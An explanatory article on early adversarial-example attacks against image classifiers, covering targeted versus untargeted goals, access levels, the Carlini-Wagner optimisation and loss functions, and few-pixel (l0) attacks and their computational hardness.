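# Targeted black-box and few-pixel (l0) attacks on image classifiers: the early formulations and their influence

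## What an adversarial example is and what an attacker can see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) started with a photograph that Inception-v3, Google's image-recognition network, labelled "bagel" with 97.0% confidence and "grand piano" with 0.0006%. After they made changes too faint for a person to notice, the network's top label was "grand piano".

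Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, where they changed randomly chosen photographs so that a network labelled them "ostrich". Such changes are very different from random noise. On one of their networks for handwritten digits, random noise with a spread of 0.3, on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, caused errors on 4.3% of the images, while adversarial changes averaging 0.065 caused errors on all of them. An attacker has to search for changes that work this well, and the difficulty of the search depends mostly on which wrong answer they want and how much of the model they can see.

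### From pixels to a label

To a computer, a picture is a list of numbers: one brightness value per pixel in a grey image, three (red, green and blue) in a colour one. A classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one score for each class it can recognise. A neural network does this in two steps. Its layers first compute one raw number per class, and these raw numbers are the logits, which can take any value, positive or negative. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into positive scores that add up to 1. If Z(x)ₖ is the logit of class k for the image x, the score of class k is

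F(x)ₖ = exp(Z(x)ₖ) / Σᵢ exp(Z(x)ᵢ)

where the sum runs over all classes.

A classifier with three classes might produce logits of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.3. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 3.32 and 1.35, and dividing each by their sum, 12.06, gives scores of about 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. The predicted label is the class with the highest score, here the first. The scores depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 5 to all three would not change them. The highest score can be small when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes the average score is 0.1%, so "grand piano" could come first with just over 0.6%.

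The gradient of a score or logit with respect to a pixel is the rate at which it changes as that pixel gets brighter and everything else stays fixed. If the second class's logit has a gradient of 0.5 at some pixel, brightening the pixel by 0.1 raises the logit by about 0.05; the figure is approximate because the gradient itself changes with the image. Anyone who has the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can compute the gradient for every pixel at once by backpropagation, a single backward pass through the layers. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses it to adjust the image.

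Small changes to the pixels can be enough to change the label this way. Suppose the three-class model reads a grey image of 784 pixels, and the attacker must close a gap of 0.8 between two logits to make the second class win. Each pixel affects the gap at a rate of only 0.02 per unit of brightness, so changing a single pixel from black to white would move it by at most 0.02. But shifting every pixel by 0.06 in the helpful direction moves the gap by 784 × 0.02 × 0.06, or about 0.94, which is enough to change the label. This arithmetic doesn't require a deep network, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that linear classifiers have the same problem.

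### Measuring the change

How slight a change is depends on the measure. The l-infinity distance between two images is the largest change to any single value, which is 0.06 in the example above. The l2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which in that example is 0.06 × √784 = 1.68. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 on both measures, so this edit is smaller than the first by l2 but much larger by l-infinity. Few-pixel attacks use a third measure, the l0 distance, which counts the changed pixels. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built attacks for all three measures and regarded none as a perfect match for what people perceive as similar.

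Most of the early experiments use one of three image collections.

| Collection | Content | Image size | Numbers per image | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, grey | 28 × 28 | 784 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 10 |
| ImageNet | Larger colour photographs | 299 × 299 for Inception-v3 | 268,203 | 1,000 |

ImageNet photographs come in many sizes, and networks process them at different resolutions. Image size matters when comparing results, because twenty changed pixels make up 2.6% of an MNIST image but only about 0.02% of an ImageNet image at Inception-v3's resolution.

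### Any wrong label, or a chosen one

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular label that the attacker chose beforehand. Older papers define these goals slightly differently. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) ranked four goals, from merely lowering the model's confidence up to "source/target misclassification", which means making the classifier give a specific image a specific label. Most later papers call that last goal a targeted attack. In the 2015 ranking, "targeted misclassification" was an easier goal, which an attacker could also meet with a meaningless pattern that the classifier gave the chosen label.

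An untargeted attack amounts to trying every wrong label and keeping whichever one is nearest. So a result for a targeted attack depends heavily on how the experimenter chose the target, and Carlini and Wagner reported three versions. In the average case they drew the target at random from the wrong labels. In the best case they attacked every wrong label and reported the easiest, and in the worst case they reported the hardest. (On ImageNet, where trying all 999 would have taken too long, they sampled 100.)

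Carlini and Wagner's tests of the fast gradient sign method show how much these can differ. The method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, computes the gradient once and shifts every pixel by the same amount, up or down, whichever favours the target. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest shift that worked and counted it as a success regardless of its size.

| Success of fast gradient sign | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
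|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 51% | 1% |
| ImageNet (Inception-v3) | 100% (any wrong label) | 2% | 0% (least likely label) |

On ImageNet the method almost never produced the label the attacker had asked for, although the first column alone suggests that it had solved the problem. An untargeted attack can succeed with any wrong label, and with 1,000 classes there is nearly always one close by. When the target is chosen at random, the attacker can't settle for a nearby label, so success is evidence that the attacker can control the classifier's output. This control also matters in practice, because a person trying to pass as a particular employee at a face scanner gains nothing from being mistaken for a stranger.

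Another weakness of the best case is that it credits the attack with the model's own mistakes. If a classifier is right on only 80% of images, a best-case attack doesn't need to change the other 20%.

Stronger attacks reach every target, but they have to change the image more than when any wrong label will do. Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack succeeded on every Inception-v3 image they tried, with an average distance of 0.32 for any wrong label, 0.96 for a random target and 2.22 for the least likely one. Robustness figures from untargeted and targeted attacks are therefore not interchangeable.

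### Levels of access

An attacker has the most access possible when they have the model's weights, which researchers call white-box access. Anyone who downloads a published model has it, as does a company testing its own product. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test systems against the worst case, since few outside attackers would know so much about a commercial model.

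An attacker without the model's weights has only black-box access and cannot compute gradients by backpropagation. The most useful form of black-box access returns the scores of all classes. The attacker can then estimate the gradient by submitting an image (one query), changing it slightly, submitting it again and comparing the scores.

*SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks by Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), gives the example of a model running on the attacker's own machine inside a secure enclave (hardware that keeps the weights encrypted), which the attacker could query without limit. Services with very few classes can also reveal all their class probabilities. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, by Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), cites a filter for unsafe images from the company Clarifai that returned a single probability, which is enough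 to work out the other in a two-class model. Queries to that service cost money, though. At $2.40 per thousand, the lowest rate the paper quotes beyond a small initial allowance, a million queries would cost about $2,400.

Services that recognise thousands of things usually return scores for only some of them. Google Cloud returns ten labels by default, each with a score between 0 and 1. Amazon's AWS image-labelling service leaves out labels below 55% confidence by default. This makes targeted attacks especially difficult, because a target that starts with a score near zero isn't on the list, so the attacker has no score to increase. Suya and colleagues consider partial scores the most likely situation for attacks on deployed services, yet they found only one attack in the literature designed for it, by Ilyas and colleagues.

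At the next level down, the attacker sees only the label. A face-recognition lock returns "match" or "no match", and Ilyas and colleagues give the example of Google Photos, which tagged pictures without showing scores. Most small edits to an image leave its label unchanged, so the attacker can't tell whether an edit helped until the label changes. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) argued that this setting deserved far more attention, because real applications such as autonomous cars rarely expose confidence scores. This seems to conflict with the view of Suya and colleagues, but the two groups probably have different products in mind. Google's and Amazon's documentation supports Suya and colleagues on paid labelling services, whereas the maker of a car or a phone app has no reason to show its scores to anyone.

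At the lowest level of access, which Chen and colleagues call the "no-box" setting, the attacker cannot query the model at all. Suya and colleagues describe someone who writes malware to get past a victim's filter but cannot test it on that filter first. The attacker is left with a transfer attack, which means making the adversarial example on another model and then using it on the real one. There is some reason to expect this to work, because Szegedy and colleagues had already found that networks trained on separate halves of a dataset misclassify some of the same adversarial examples.

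Papernot and colleagues compared two of these positions to code-breaking. An attacker who can submit inputs is like a cryptanalyst who chooses which messages to have encrypted, while one who can only collect inputs and outputs is like a cryptanalyst who cannot choose the messages.

The ladder leaves out other factors that matter, such as a cap on the number of queries or how much the attacker knows about the training data. An attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights falls between white-box and black-box, and NIST calls this case "gray-box". Authors also disagree about what "black-box" includes. Ilyas and colleagues start from a black box that returns every score and treat the other settings as restrictions on it, while NIST's definition also covers attackers with no query access. When a paper reports a black-box success rate, it is worth checking which outputs the attacker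 received.

### Early chronology

NIST dates the attacks on linear spam filters by Dalvi and colleagues and by Lowd and Meek to 2004. Attacks on neural networks start in 2013 with Biggio and colleagues and, independently, Szegedy and colleagues, whose paper appeared that December. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy followed in December 2014 and Papernot and colleagues in November 2015. Four groups published in 2016: Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow; Carlini and Wagner; Liu and colleagues; and Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan. Chen and colleagues published in August 2017, Brendel and colleagues in December 2017, and Ilyas and colleagues in 2018.

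## Stating a targeted attack as an optimisation problem

A targeted attacker is looking for the image closest to the original that gets the target label. Carlini and Wagner, who took the idea from Szegedy and colleagues, write the problem as

minimise D(x, x + δ)

subject to C(x + δ) = t and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

Here x is the original image, δ is the change to it, D is a distance such as l2, C returns the classifier's label and t is the target. The last condition, known as a box constraint, keeps every pixel between black and white so that the result is a valid image.

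### Why gradients can't use the label

With white-box access, the obvious method is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the quantity being minimised. This works for the l2 distance but not for the label. In the three-class model from the previous section, the logits are 2.0, 1.2 and 0.3. If class 3 is the target, a change that raises the third logit from 0.3 to 0.4 is progress, but the label is still class 1. The label changes only where a different logit becomes the largest. Its gradient is zero everywhere else, so gradient descent has no direction to follow.

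The label condition is also non-convex, as Matyasko and Chau (2021) point out in *PDPGD*. A set of images is convex if the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. The images that a network labels "ostrich" don't form a convex set, so standard convex optimisation methods, which guarantee the best solution, don't apply.

### A penalty instead of a constraint

Szegedy and colleagues replaced the label condition with a loss that changes smoothly:

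minimise c·‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t)

subject only to the box constraint. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the target's score. In the three-class example the target's score is 0.11 and the cross-entropy is 2.19. Lifting the third logit to 0.4 lowers it to 2.10, so descent now registers the progress that the label hid.

The constant c sets the weight of the distance relative to the other term. If c is too large, the distance dominates and the image stays close to the original, with its old label. If it is too small, the attack reaches the target but changes the image more than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues therefore used a line search over c, repeating the optimisation for each value. They describe this as finding the minimum c that works, but "minimum" looks like a slip, since their c multiplies the distance and the closest image should therefore come from the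 largest c that works.

For each value of c they used box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from recent gradients and keeps every variable within set bounds. This method found a very close adversarial example for every image they tried on every network. On 64 photographs and AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, the average change was 0.0065 per value, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

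The method was slow, however. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that it required too much computation to use during training, when a network would constantly need new adversarial examples.

### The Carlini-Wagner loss

Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty but treated the choice of loss as an open question. They looked for a function f that is at most zero exactly when the classifier gives the target label, so that "f ≤ 0" could stand in for the label condition. They tried seven, and the one they found most effective was the sixth:

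f₆(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , 0 )

This is the margin loss on the logits, cut off at zero. In the three-class example, class 1 has the highest logit apart from the target, so f₆ = 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.7. Attackers who see only the model's scores later used a version of the same loss.

Suppose brightening a certain pixel raises the first logit at a rate of 0.2 and lowers the third at a rate of 0.3. Then f₆ has a gradient of 0.5 at that pixel, and darkening it by 0.1 lowers f₆ by about 0.05, to 1.65. A gradient step adjusts all the pixels at once to lower f₆, each in proportion to its gradient. The second logit has no effect on the step until the first drops below it and class 2 becomes the rival. Once the third logit has overtaken both, f₆ and its gradient are zero, so f₆ no longer changes the image.

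The full objective is

minimise D(x, x + δ) + c·f(x + δ)

with c now multiplying the loss, so the attacker wants the smallest c that works. A simplified case shows why. Let s be the l2 distance from the original and suppose that f₆ falls by 1 for every unit of distance, so that the target draws level at s = 1.7. Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack squares the distance, which makes the objective s² + c·max(1.7 − s, 0). While the target is still behind, the lowest point is at s = c/2. With c = 2 the image stops at a distance of 1, well short of the target. With c = 3.4 it stops at exactly 1.7. A larger c gives the same answer, because beyond 1.7 only the distance is left to minimise.

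On MNIST, the attack with f₆ rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. When c was above 1 it always succeeded, but the changes to the image grew larger as c increased. Carlini and Wagner attribute this growth to the first steps of the optimisation, which follow whichever direction lowers f fastest and largely ignore distance when c is large. For 70% of images, the smallest c that worked gave a distance within 5% of the best one over all c, and for 98% it was within 30%. Their attack finds this value of c by binary search, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success.

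### Keeping pixels valid

One version of L-BFGS handles box constraints, but Carlini and Wagner preferred Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable. Adam, plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum all gave results of the same quality, but Adam converged much faster. None of the three handles box constraints, so Carlini and Wagner compared three ways of adding one.

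Projected descent takes an ordinary step and then clips any pixel that has left the range from 0 to 1. This can disrupt optimisers with momentum, because they carry information from one step to the next and clipping changes the image in between. Clipped descent leaves the variables unconstrained and clips them only inside f. A pixel that has drifted to 1.4 then counts as 1, and small changes to it have no effect on f, so the gradient of f doesn't move it back into range.

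The third method changes the variable. Instead of adjusting the pixel directly, the attack adjusts a number wᵢ that can take any value, and sets

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel lies between 0 and 1. A w of 0 gives mid-grey, 1 gives a brightness of 0.88 and 3 gives 0.998. Pure black and pure white would need an infinite w, so the implementation stretches the range very slightly.

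### Confidence and rounding

The final l2 attack uses this change of variable together with a small extension of f₆:

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

With κ = 0, which Carlini and Wagner used in their main tests, the loss term stops pushing the image towards the target class once the target's logit equals the highest of the other logits. With κ = 20, it continues until the target's logit is 20 higher, which makes the target's softmax score about 485 million times the runner-up's. A high κ requires a larger change to the image but makes the adversarial example more likely to transfer to another network. Carlini and Wagner tested this with two MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data. The share of adversarial examples that transferred from one to the other rose steadily with κ and was close to 100% at about κ = 20.

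Gradient descent can also settle in a poor local minimum, where every small step increases the objective although a better solution exists elsewhere. To reduce this risk, the attack starts from several random points no further from the original image than the closest adversarial example found so far.

The optimiser treats brightness as a continuous number, but an image file stores one of 256 levels, so the result has to be rounded. Carlini and Wagner ignored this during the search and rounded at the end. Rounding matters much more for their attack than for the fast gradient sign method at a shift of 0.1, which is about 25 levels. Their average l2 distance for a random ImageNet target was 0.96. Spread evenly over the 268,203 numbers in the image, this would change each by less than half a level, and rounding would erase all of it. The attack still works after rounding because it changes some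 pixels more than others. When rounding did undo an attack, a greedy search that changed one pixel value at a time always restored it, and the success rates they report are for rounded images.

### Comparing the seven losses

To choose among the losses, Carlini and Wagner tested each of the seven with each of the three box methods on 1,000 random instances. Each run used 20 rounds of binary search over c, with 10,000 Adam steps per round. The results below are for MNIST with a random target and the change of variable. The mean distance covers successful attacks only.

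| Loss | What it measures | Mean l2 distance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | Cross-entropy for the target, shifted by a constant | 4.35 | 100% |
| f₂ | Margin between probabilities, cut off at zero | 3.22 | 44% |
| f₃ | Smoothed version of f₂ | 3.47 | 44% |
| f₄ | How far the target's probability is below 0.5 | 4.03 | 55% |
| f₅ | A logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% |
| f₆ | Margin between logits, cut off at zero | 3.47 | 100% |
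| f₇ | Smoothed version of f₆ | 3.53 | 100% |

(The formulas printed for f₁ and f₅ contain slips. The one for f₅ takes the logarithm of a number that can never be positive.)

The mean for f₂ looks better than the one for f₆ only because f₂ failed on more than half of the instances, presumably the harder ones. Carlini and Wagner say that the best and worst losses differ in quality by a factor of three, and call cross-entropy the worst performer. Their table doesn't fully support this. Cross-entropy was the weakest of the losses that always succeeded, with changes about 25% larger than those of f₆, but f₂, f₃ and f₄ often failed altogether.

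The choice of box-constraint method mattered less for the good losses than for the poor ones. With f₆ and a random target, the mean distance was 3.41 for projected descent, 3.47 for the tanh change of variable and 4.11 for clipped descent, so the change of variable has no measurable advantage over simple projection here. With f₂, one of the poor losses, projection raised the success rate from 44% to 74%, but the mean distance rose to 15.06.

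These distances help compare the losses, but they aren't the final attack's results. In the main tests on MNIST, the finished l2 attack needed an average distance of 1.76 for a random target. For the easiest target it needed 1.36, compared with 2.11 for DeepFool, an earlier untargeted attack. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10, where it needed 0.17 and DeepFool needed 0.85.

### Why some losses do badly

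Carlini and Wagner's explanation has four steps.

1. On a straight line from the original image to an adversarial one, the target's logit rises almost linearly. They checked this on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found correlations above 0.9.
2. Softmax turns a steady rise in the logit into an S-shaped rise in the probability, which is nearly flat at first and steep in the middle. In a two-class model, a target that is 14 logits behind has a probability of about one in 1.2 million, and its slope there is about as small.
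3. A loss built on the probability therefore has a tiny gradient at the original image and a large one near the adversarial example. The averages they report are about 2⁻²⁰ and 2⁻¹.
4. The attack can get away from the original only if c is large enough to make up for the tiny gradient, which means about a million. Once the gradient has grown, the same c is far too large, and the search turns greedy. No single c suits the whole journey.

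With f₆, the logits change almost linearly along the path, so the gradient stays roughly the same size. A single value of c can therefore balance distance against loss throughout.

The argument is convincing for f₄, and Carlini and Wagner did find an average c of 10⁶ for that loss. They also apply it to cross-entropy, where it is less convincing. In its textbook form, cross-entropy takes the logarithm of the probability, which undoes most of the flattening by softmax. Its gradient with respect to the target's logit is the target's probability minus 1. In the three-class example, this is −0.89, compared with −0.10 for f₄. For a target whose probability is near zero, it is almost exactly −1, compared with almost zero for f₄. The paper switches from f₄ to f₁ in the middle of the argument, so the measured gradients may be those of f₄, which would leave the weaker result for cross-entropy unexplained.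 Cross-entropy did have a serious practical weakness on networks with defensive distillation, a defence of the time, because its gradients there were so small that the computer rounded them to zero.

### Are the two problems equivalent?

Carlini and Wagner call the penalised problem equivalent to the original, meaning that for some c both have the same best solution. Szegedy and colleagues expected the penalised problem to give an exact answer only for convex losses. Which claim holds depends on the loss and the optimiser.

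Suppose the attacker has only three images to choose from. The original is at distance 0, with the target behind by 1. Image A is at distance 1, with the target just level, and image B is at distance 1.2, with the target ahead by 5. The attack should return A, the closest image that works. If f is the plain margin without a cut-off, the objective is c for the original, 1 for A and 1.2 − 5c for B. A has a lower objective than the original only if c is above 1, and a lower objective than B only if c is below 0.04. No c satisfies both, so the attack can never return A.

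A convex loss rules this out because it can't fall slowly at first and then much faster, as a neural network's loss can. The cut-off at zero also solves the problem, because B's large lead no longer lowers its objective. B's objective becomes 1.2, and A has the lowest objective for every c above 1.

The claim of equivalence therefore holds for non-convex networks too if the attack uses f₆, the optimiser always finds the best solution, and the margin does not flatten out just before it reaches zero. If the margin does flatten out there, the penalty near the boundary is always too weak to outweigh the distance term, and the optimiser returns an image just short of being classified as the target.

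Gradient descent does not always find the optimal solution. If it did, raising c beyond the smallest value that works would not change the result, because a higher c only increases the penalty on images that miss the target class. But on MNIST the distances grew once c passed 1, so gradient descent must have been finding worse solutions. The equivalence holds only for optimal solutions, which nobody can compute for a large network. The distance measured with such an attack is therefore an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

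### Minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks

Both formulations so far belong to minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that succeeds. A fixed-budget attack swaps the objective and the constraint:

minimise loss(x + δ, t)

subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and the box constraint

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which compares 102 implementations of 20 attacks, describes the two problems as different ways of trading off a small change against a confident error. The fixed-budget problem is easier because it drops the awkward label condition and its limit on the size of the change is convex for the l1, l2 and l-infinity distances. (The l1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes.) The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent (PGD) both address the fixed-budget problem. PGD takes many small steps and pulls the image back within the budget after each one.

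A fixed-budget attack either succeeds or fails at a single value of ε. To measure a model's robustness at ten budgets, a tester has to run PGD ten times, as Matyasko and Chau point out. A minimum-norm attack returns a distance for every image, and the tester can use these distances to compute robust accuracy at any budget. A fixed-budget attack can also be converted into a minimum-norm one by searching over ε. Cinà and colleagues did this in their benchmark by doubling or halving ε until they had one success and one failure, then running a binary search between the two values, as Carlini and Wagner did for c.

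Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue that a single budget is also misleading, because the robustness curves of two models can cross. They ranked 20 defended CIFAR-10 networks at a range of l2 budgets with AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, and 17 changed rank by at least five places. As an alternative, they built sets of minimum-norm attacks. At AutoAttack's usual l2 budget, these matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks held back for testing. Under l-infinity they did so on only 5 of the 13, though the average difference was 0.2 percentage points. A tester who cares about one l-infinity budget therefore loses little by using a fixed-budget attack.

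### What later attacks keep and what they replace

The minimum-norm attacks of 2025 and 2026 still start from the 2013 problem of finding the smallest change that alters the label and leaves a valid image. The difference between logits is also still used. Cinà and colleagues list it as one of three standard losses, along with a rescaled version of it and cross-entropy.

Cross-entropy has probably lasted because nearly all the top attacks in the benchmark now normalise or project the gradient, which separates step length from gradient size. A gradient of 2⁻²⁰ then moves the image as far as one of 2⁻¹, so the imbalance that Carlini and Wagner described no longer matters much. The choice of loss can still make a difference, however. Cinà and colleagues compared two versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on ImageNet under l2. They scored each attack by how close it came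 to the smallest changes found by any of the attacks. The version with the rescaled logit difference scored 95.9% and the one with cross-entropy 36.2%, though other differences between the two programs may have contributed.

Later authors were keenest to replace the search over c, because every new value means restarting the optimisation. The attack in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) adjusts the penalty weight during a single run, raising it while the label condition fails and lowering it otherwise. Matyasko and Chau get a similar effect by treating the problem as a game in which, at every step, one player changes the image to lower the objective and the other changes the penalty weight to raise the objective. They also replace the margin's sharp cut-off with a smooth logistic curve.

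Other attacks have no penalty weight. They keep the image within a certain radius of the original, shrinking the radius after a success and expanding it after a failure. Scionis and colleagues converted APGD into a minimum-norm attack this way, using the gradient's size to estimate the initial radius.

Projection has largely replaced the tanh variable. Carlini and Wagner's main worry about projection was that it disturbs optimisers with momentum, and the best attacks in the benchmark use momentum or Adam only occasionally. How an attack projects still matters. In *How Much Do l1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) added a cap on the change to any single value to three attacks that already limited the total change. They enforced both limits and the box constraint together after every step, which preserved up to 88 percentage points more success than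 clipping the finished result to the cap. Projecting during the run lets the optimiser make up elsewhere for the change that the cap removes, which it can't do if the clipping happens at the end.

The Carlini-Wagner attack still works fairly well on undefended networks. In the benchmark of Cinà and colleagues, the best implementation of the l2 version scored 96.0% on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, against 98.9% for the top attack. On a network with a certified defence, one with a mathematical guarantee, it scored only 60%, against 89%. The benchmark allowed each attack 2,000 forward or backward passes through the network per image. That is about half a percent of what Carlini and Wagner used when they compared loss functions, so the low score may partly reflect the attack's slowness. Scores on the undefended network also varied by implementation, from 65% to 96% across five software libraries.

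Scionis and colleagues left Carlini and Wagner's attack out of their pool of seven minimum-norm methods. They included targeted runs, aimed at the nine most likely wrong labels, but counted a run as a success if it produced any wrong label. Cinà and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks. The evidence that the newer methods find smaller changes therefore comes mostly from untargeted attacks, and it is less certain how much they improve on Carlini and Wagner's when the attacker wants one particular label.

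## Counting changed pixels: the l0 distance

The previous section mostly measured the size of a change with the l2 distance. A few-pixel attack uses the l0 distance instead. For two grey images x and x′, the l0 distance is

‖x′ − x‖₀ = the number of pixels i for which x′ᵢ ≠ xᵢ

An image that differs from the original in three pixels is at an l0 distance of 3, whether each pixel changed by one brightness level or from black to white.

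The zero in "l0" is a value of p in the family of p-norms. A p-norm raises the size of each change to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. There is no zeroth root, but if we leave the root out and let p shrink towards 0, every non-zero change counts as 1, so the sum is the number of changes. Most papers call this count the "l0 norm", although it isn't a true norm, because a norm must double when every change doubles, and the count stays the same. It is still a proper distance between images, called the Hamming distance in computer science.

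### One pixel or three channels

In a colour image each pixel has three numbers, one per colour channel, so recolouring one pixel can count as one change or as three. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, count a pixel once if any of its channels has changed. Carlini and Wagner do the same and don't consider it meaningful to let an attacker change one colour but not another. The 2015 attack by Papernot and colleagues counts every channel separately, so Carlini and Wagner used both counts when they compared their attack with it. Separate counting is still common, but Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, argue that the pixel is the natural unit because an image is a two-dimensional array of pixels.

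An attacker with a budget of 24 channel values can recolour eight pixels completely or change one channel in each of 24 pixels. With a budget of 24 pixels, the attacker can do either, and can change up to 72 channel values in all. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, ran the same untargeted attack under both ways of counting. The table gives the share of images that each model misclassified under attack.

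| Model | Budget | Counting pixels | Counting channel values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG | 50 | 98.2% | 92.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 50 | 95.8% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on l2 attacks | 24 | 85.7% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on l1 attacks | 24 | 81.0% | 38.3% |

On the last model, the choice of unit more than doubles the error. A reader who saw only "l0 budget of 24" could think the same network was fairly robust or nearly defenceless. Percentages also depend on the unit, since 50 changes are 0.1% of the pixels in a 224 × 224 image but 0.03% of its channel values.

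### Why the count is hard to minimise

Like the label, the l0 distance has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it. If an attack has brightened one pixel by 0.3, reducing that change to 0.2 or 0.01 leaves the count at 1. The count drops only when the change reaches exactly zero, so the gradient doesn't reflect any progress made before then.

The attacker also has to choose the support, the set of pixels to change. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He et al., 2026) puts the number of five-pixel sets in an MNIST image at about 2.4 × 10¹². Testing them all at a million sets per second would take four weeks, and the attacker must also find the right brightness for the five pixels in each set. At Inception-v3's resolution there are about 4.8 × 10²² such sets.

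An attack also can't move smoothly from one set of changed pixels to another. If one image differs from the original in a single pixel and another in a different pixel, the image halfway between them differs in both. The images within a given l0 budget therefore don't form a convex set, unlike those within an l1, l2 or l-infinity budget.

The third difficulty is that each change can be large. A gradient usually approximates the effect of a small change well, but a few-pixel attack may take a pixel from black to white, and the gradient can shrink or change sign along the way.

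Croce and colleagues note that PGD estimates robustness accurately under l2 and l-infinity but not under l0, and they attribute this to the discrete structure of the l0 constraint. On the VGG network in the table, a white-box version of PGD reached 87.0% error with 50 pixels, while their own attack, which uses only the network's scores, reached 98.2%.

### When taking the largest first works

For a linear classifier with two classes, the minimum number of pixels is easy to find. Suppose the margin must fall by 1.0, and four pixels can lower it by at most 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. These contributions add up, so the attacker changes the pixels with the largest effect first. The first two lower the margin by 0.8, and the third brings the total to 1.1, which is enough. No other pair lowers it by more than 0.8, so the minimum is three pixels.

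The smallest l2 change instead uses all four pixels. If each pixel can move by up to 1 in the helpful direction, this change moves them by 1, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.26. Its length is 1.52, compared with 1.55 for the best three-pixel change. Because l2 squares each change, a small change to the fourth pixel adds little to the length and lets other pixels change less. An l2 attack therefore tends to change every pixel that helps at all.

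With a third class, the greedy rule can change more pixels than necessary, even if the classifier is linear. Suppose classes A and B both lead the target by 1.0. Pixel 1 reduces both leads by 0.6, pixel 2 reduces only A's lead, by 1.0, and pixel 3 reduces only B's lead, by 1.0. The margin depends on the larger lead, so at first only pixel 1 lowers it. A greedy attack therefore takes pixel 1, which leaves both leads at 0.4. It then needs pixels 2 and 3 as well, although those two alone would have been enough.

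Even with only two classes, interactions between pixels can keep the greedy attack from finding the smallest set. A network can contain a unit that responds only when two particular pixels are both bright. Suppose that brightening both lowers the margin by 1.0 and brightening either one alone does nothing, while three other pixels lower it by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The greedy attack never tries the pair and ends up with three pixels instead of two. This set is minimal, because removing any one of the three would make the attack fail, but it isn't the minimum, because the pair is smaller. Carlini and Wagner say that their own l0 attack also finds a minimal set but not necessarily a minimum one.

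### Is the problem NP-hard?

In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019) state that finding the smallest l0 change is NP-hard. This means the problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. But the works they cite are about sparse approximation, least squares and convex optimisation, not neural networks. A general problem can be hard even when a special case is easy, as the two-class linear example shows, so these citations don't prove that the problem is NP-hard for neural network classifiers.

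*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, by Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), examines how hard it is to decide whether flipping at most k yes-or-no inputs can change a model's output. For a linear classifier, taking the largest contributions first answers the question quickly. For networks of ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, the paper proves that the problem is NP-complete (NP-hard, with solutions that are quick to check), even when the network has only a few layers.

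Their proof starts from vertex cover, a known NP-complete puzzle. Given a road map, the task is to choose as few junctions as possible so that every road has a chosen junction on at least one end. Here is one way to turn this puzzle into an attack.

1. Give the image one pixel for each junction and start with all of them black.
2. Give the network one ReLU for each road, with the output max(1 − xᵤ − xᵥ, 0), where u and v are the junctions at its ends. Each of these starts at 1.
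3. Let the label change only when all of these outputs are zero.

Turning a pixel white sets the output to zero for every road that meets at its junction. The smallest set of pixels that changes the label therefore matches the smallest set of junctions that touches every road, so a fast method for the attack would also solve the puzzle. The construction still works when pixels can take any brightness between 0 and 1, because a road's output reaches zero only if at least one of its two pixels has changed. The statement in *SparseFool* is therefore correct for image classifiers, although the papers it cites don't prove it.

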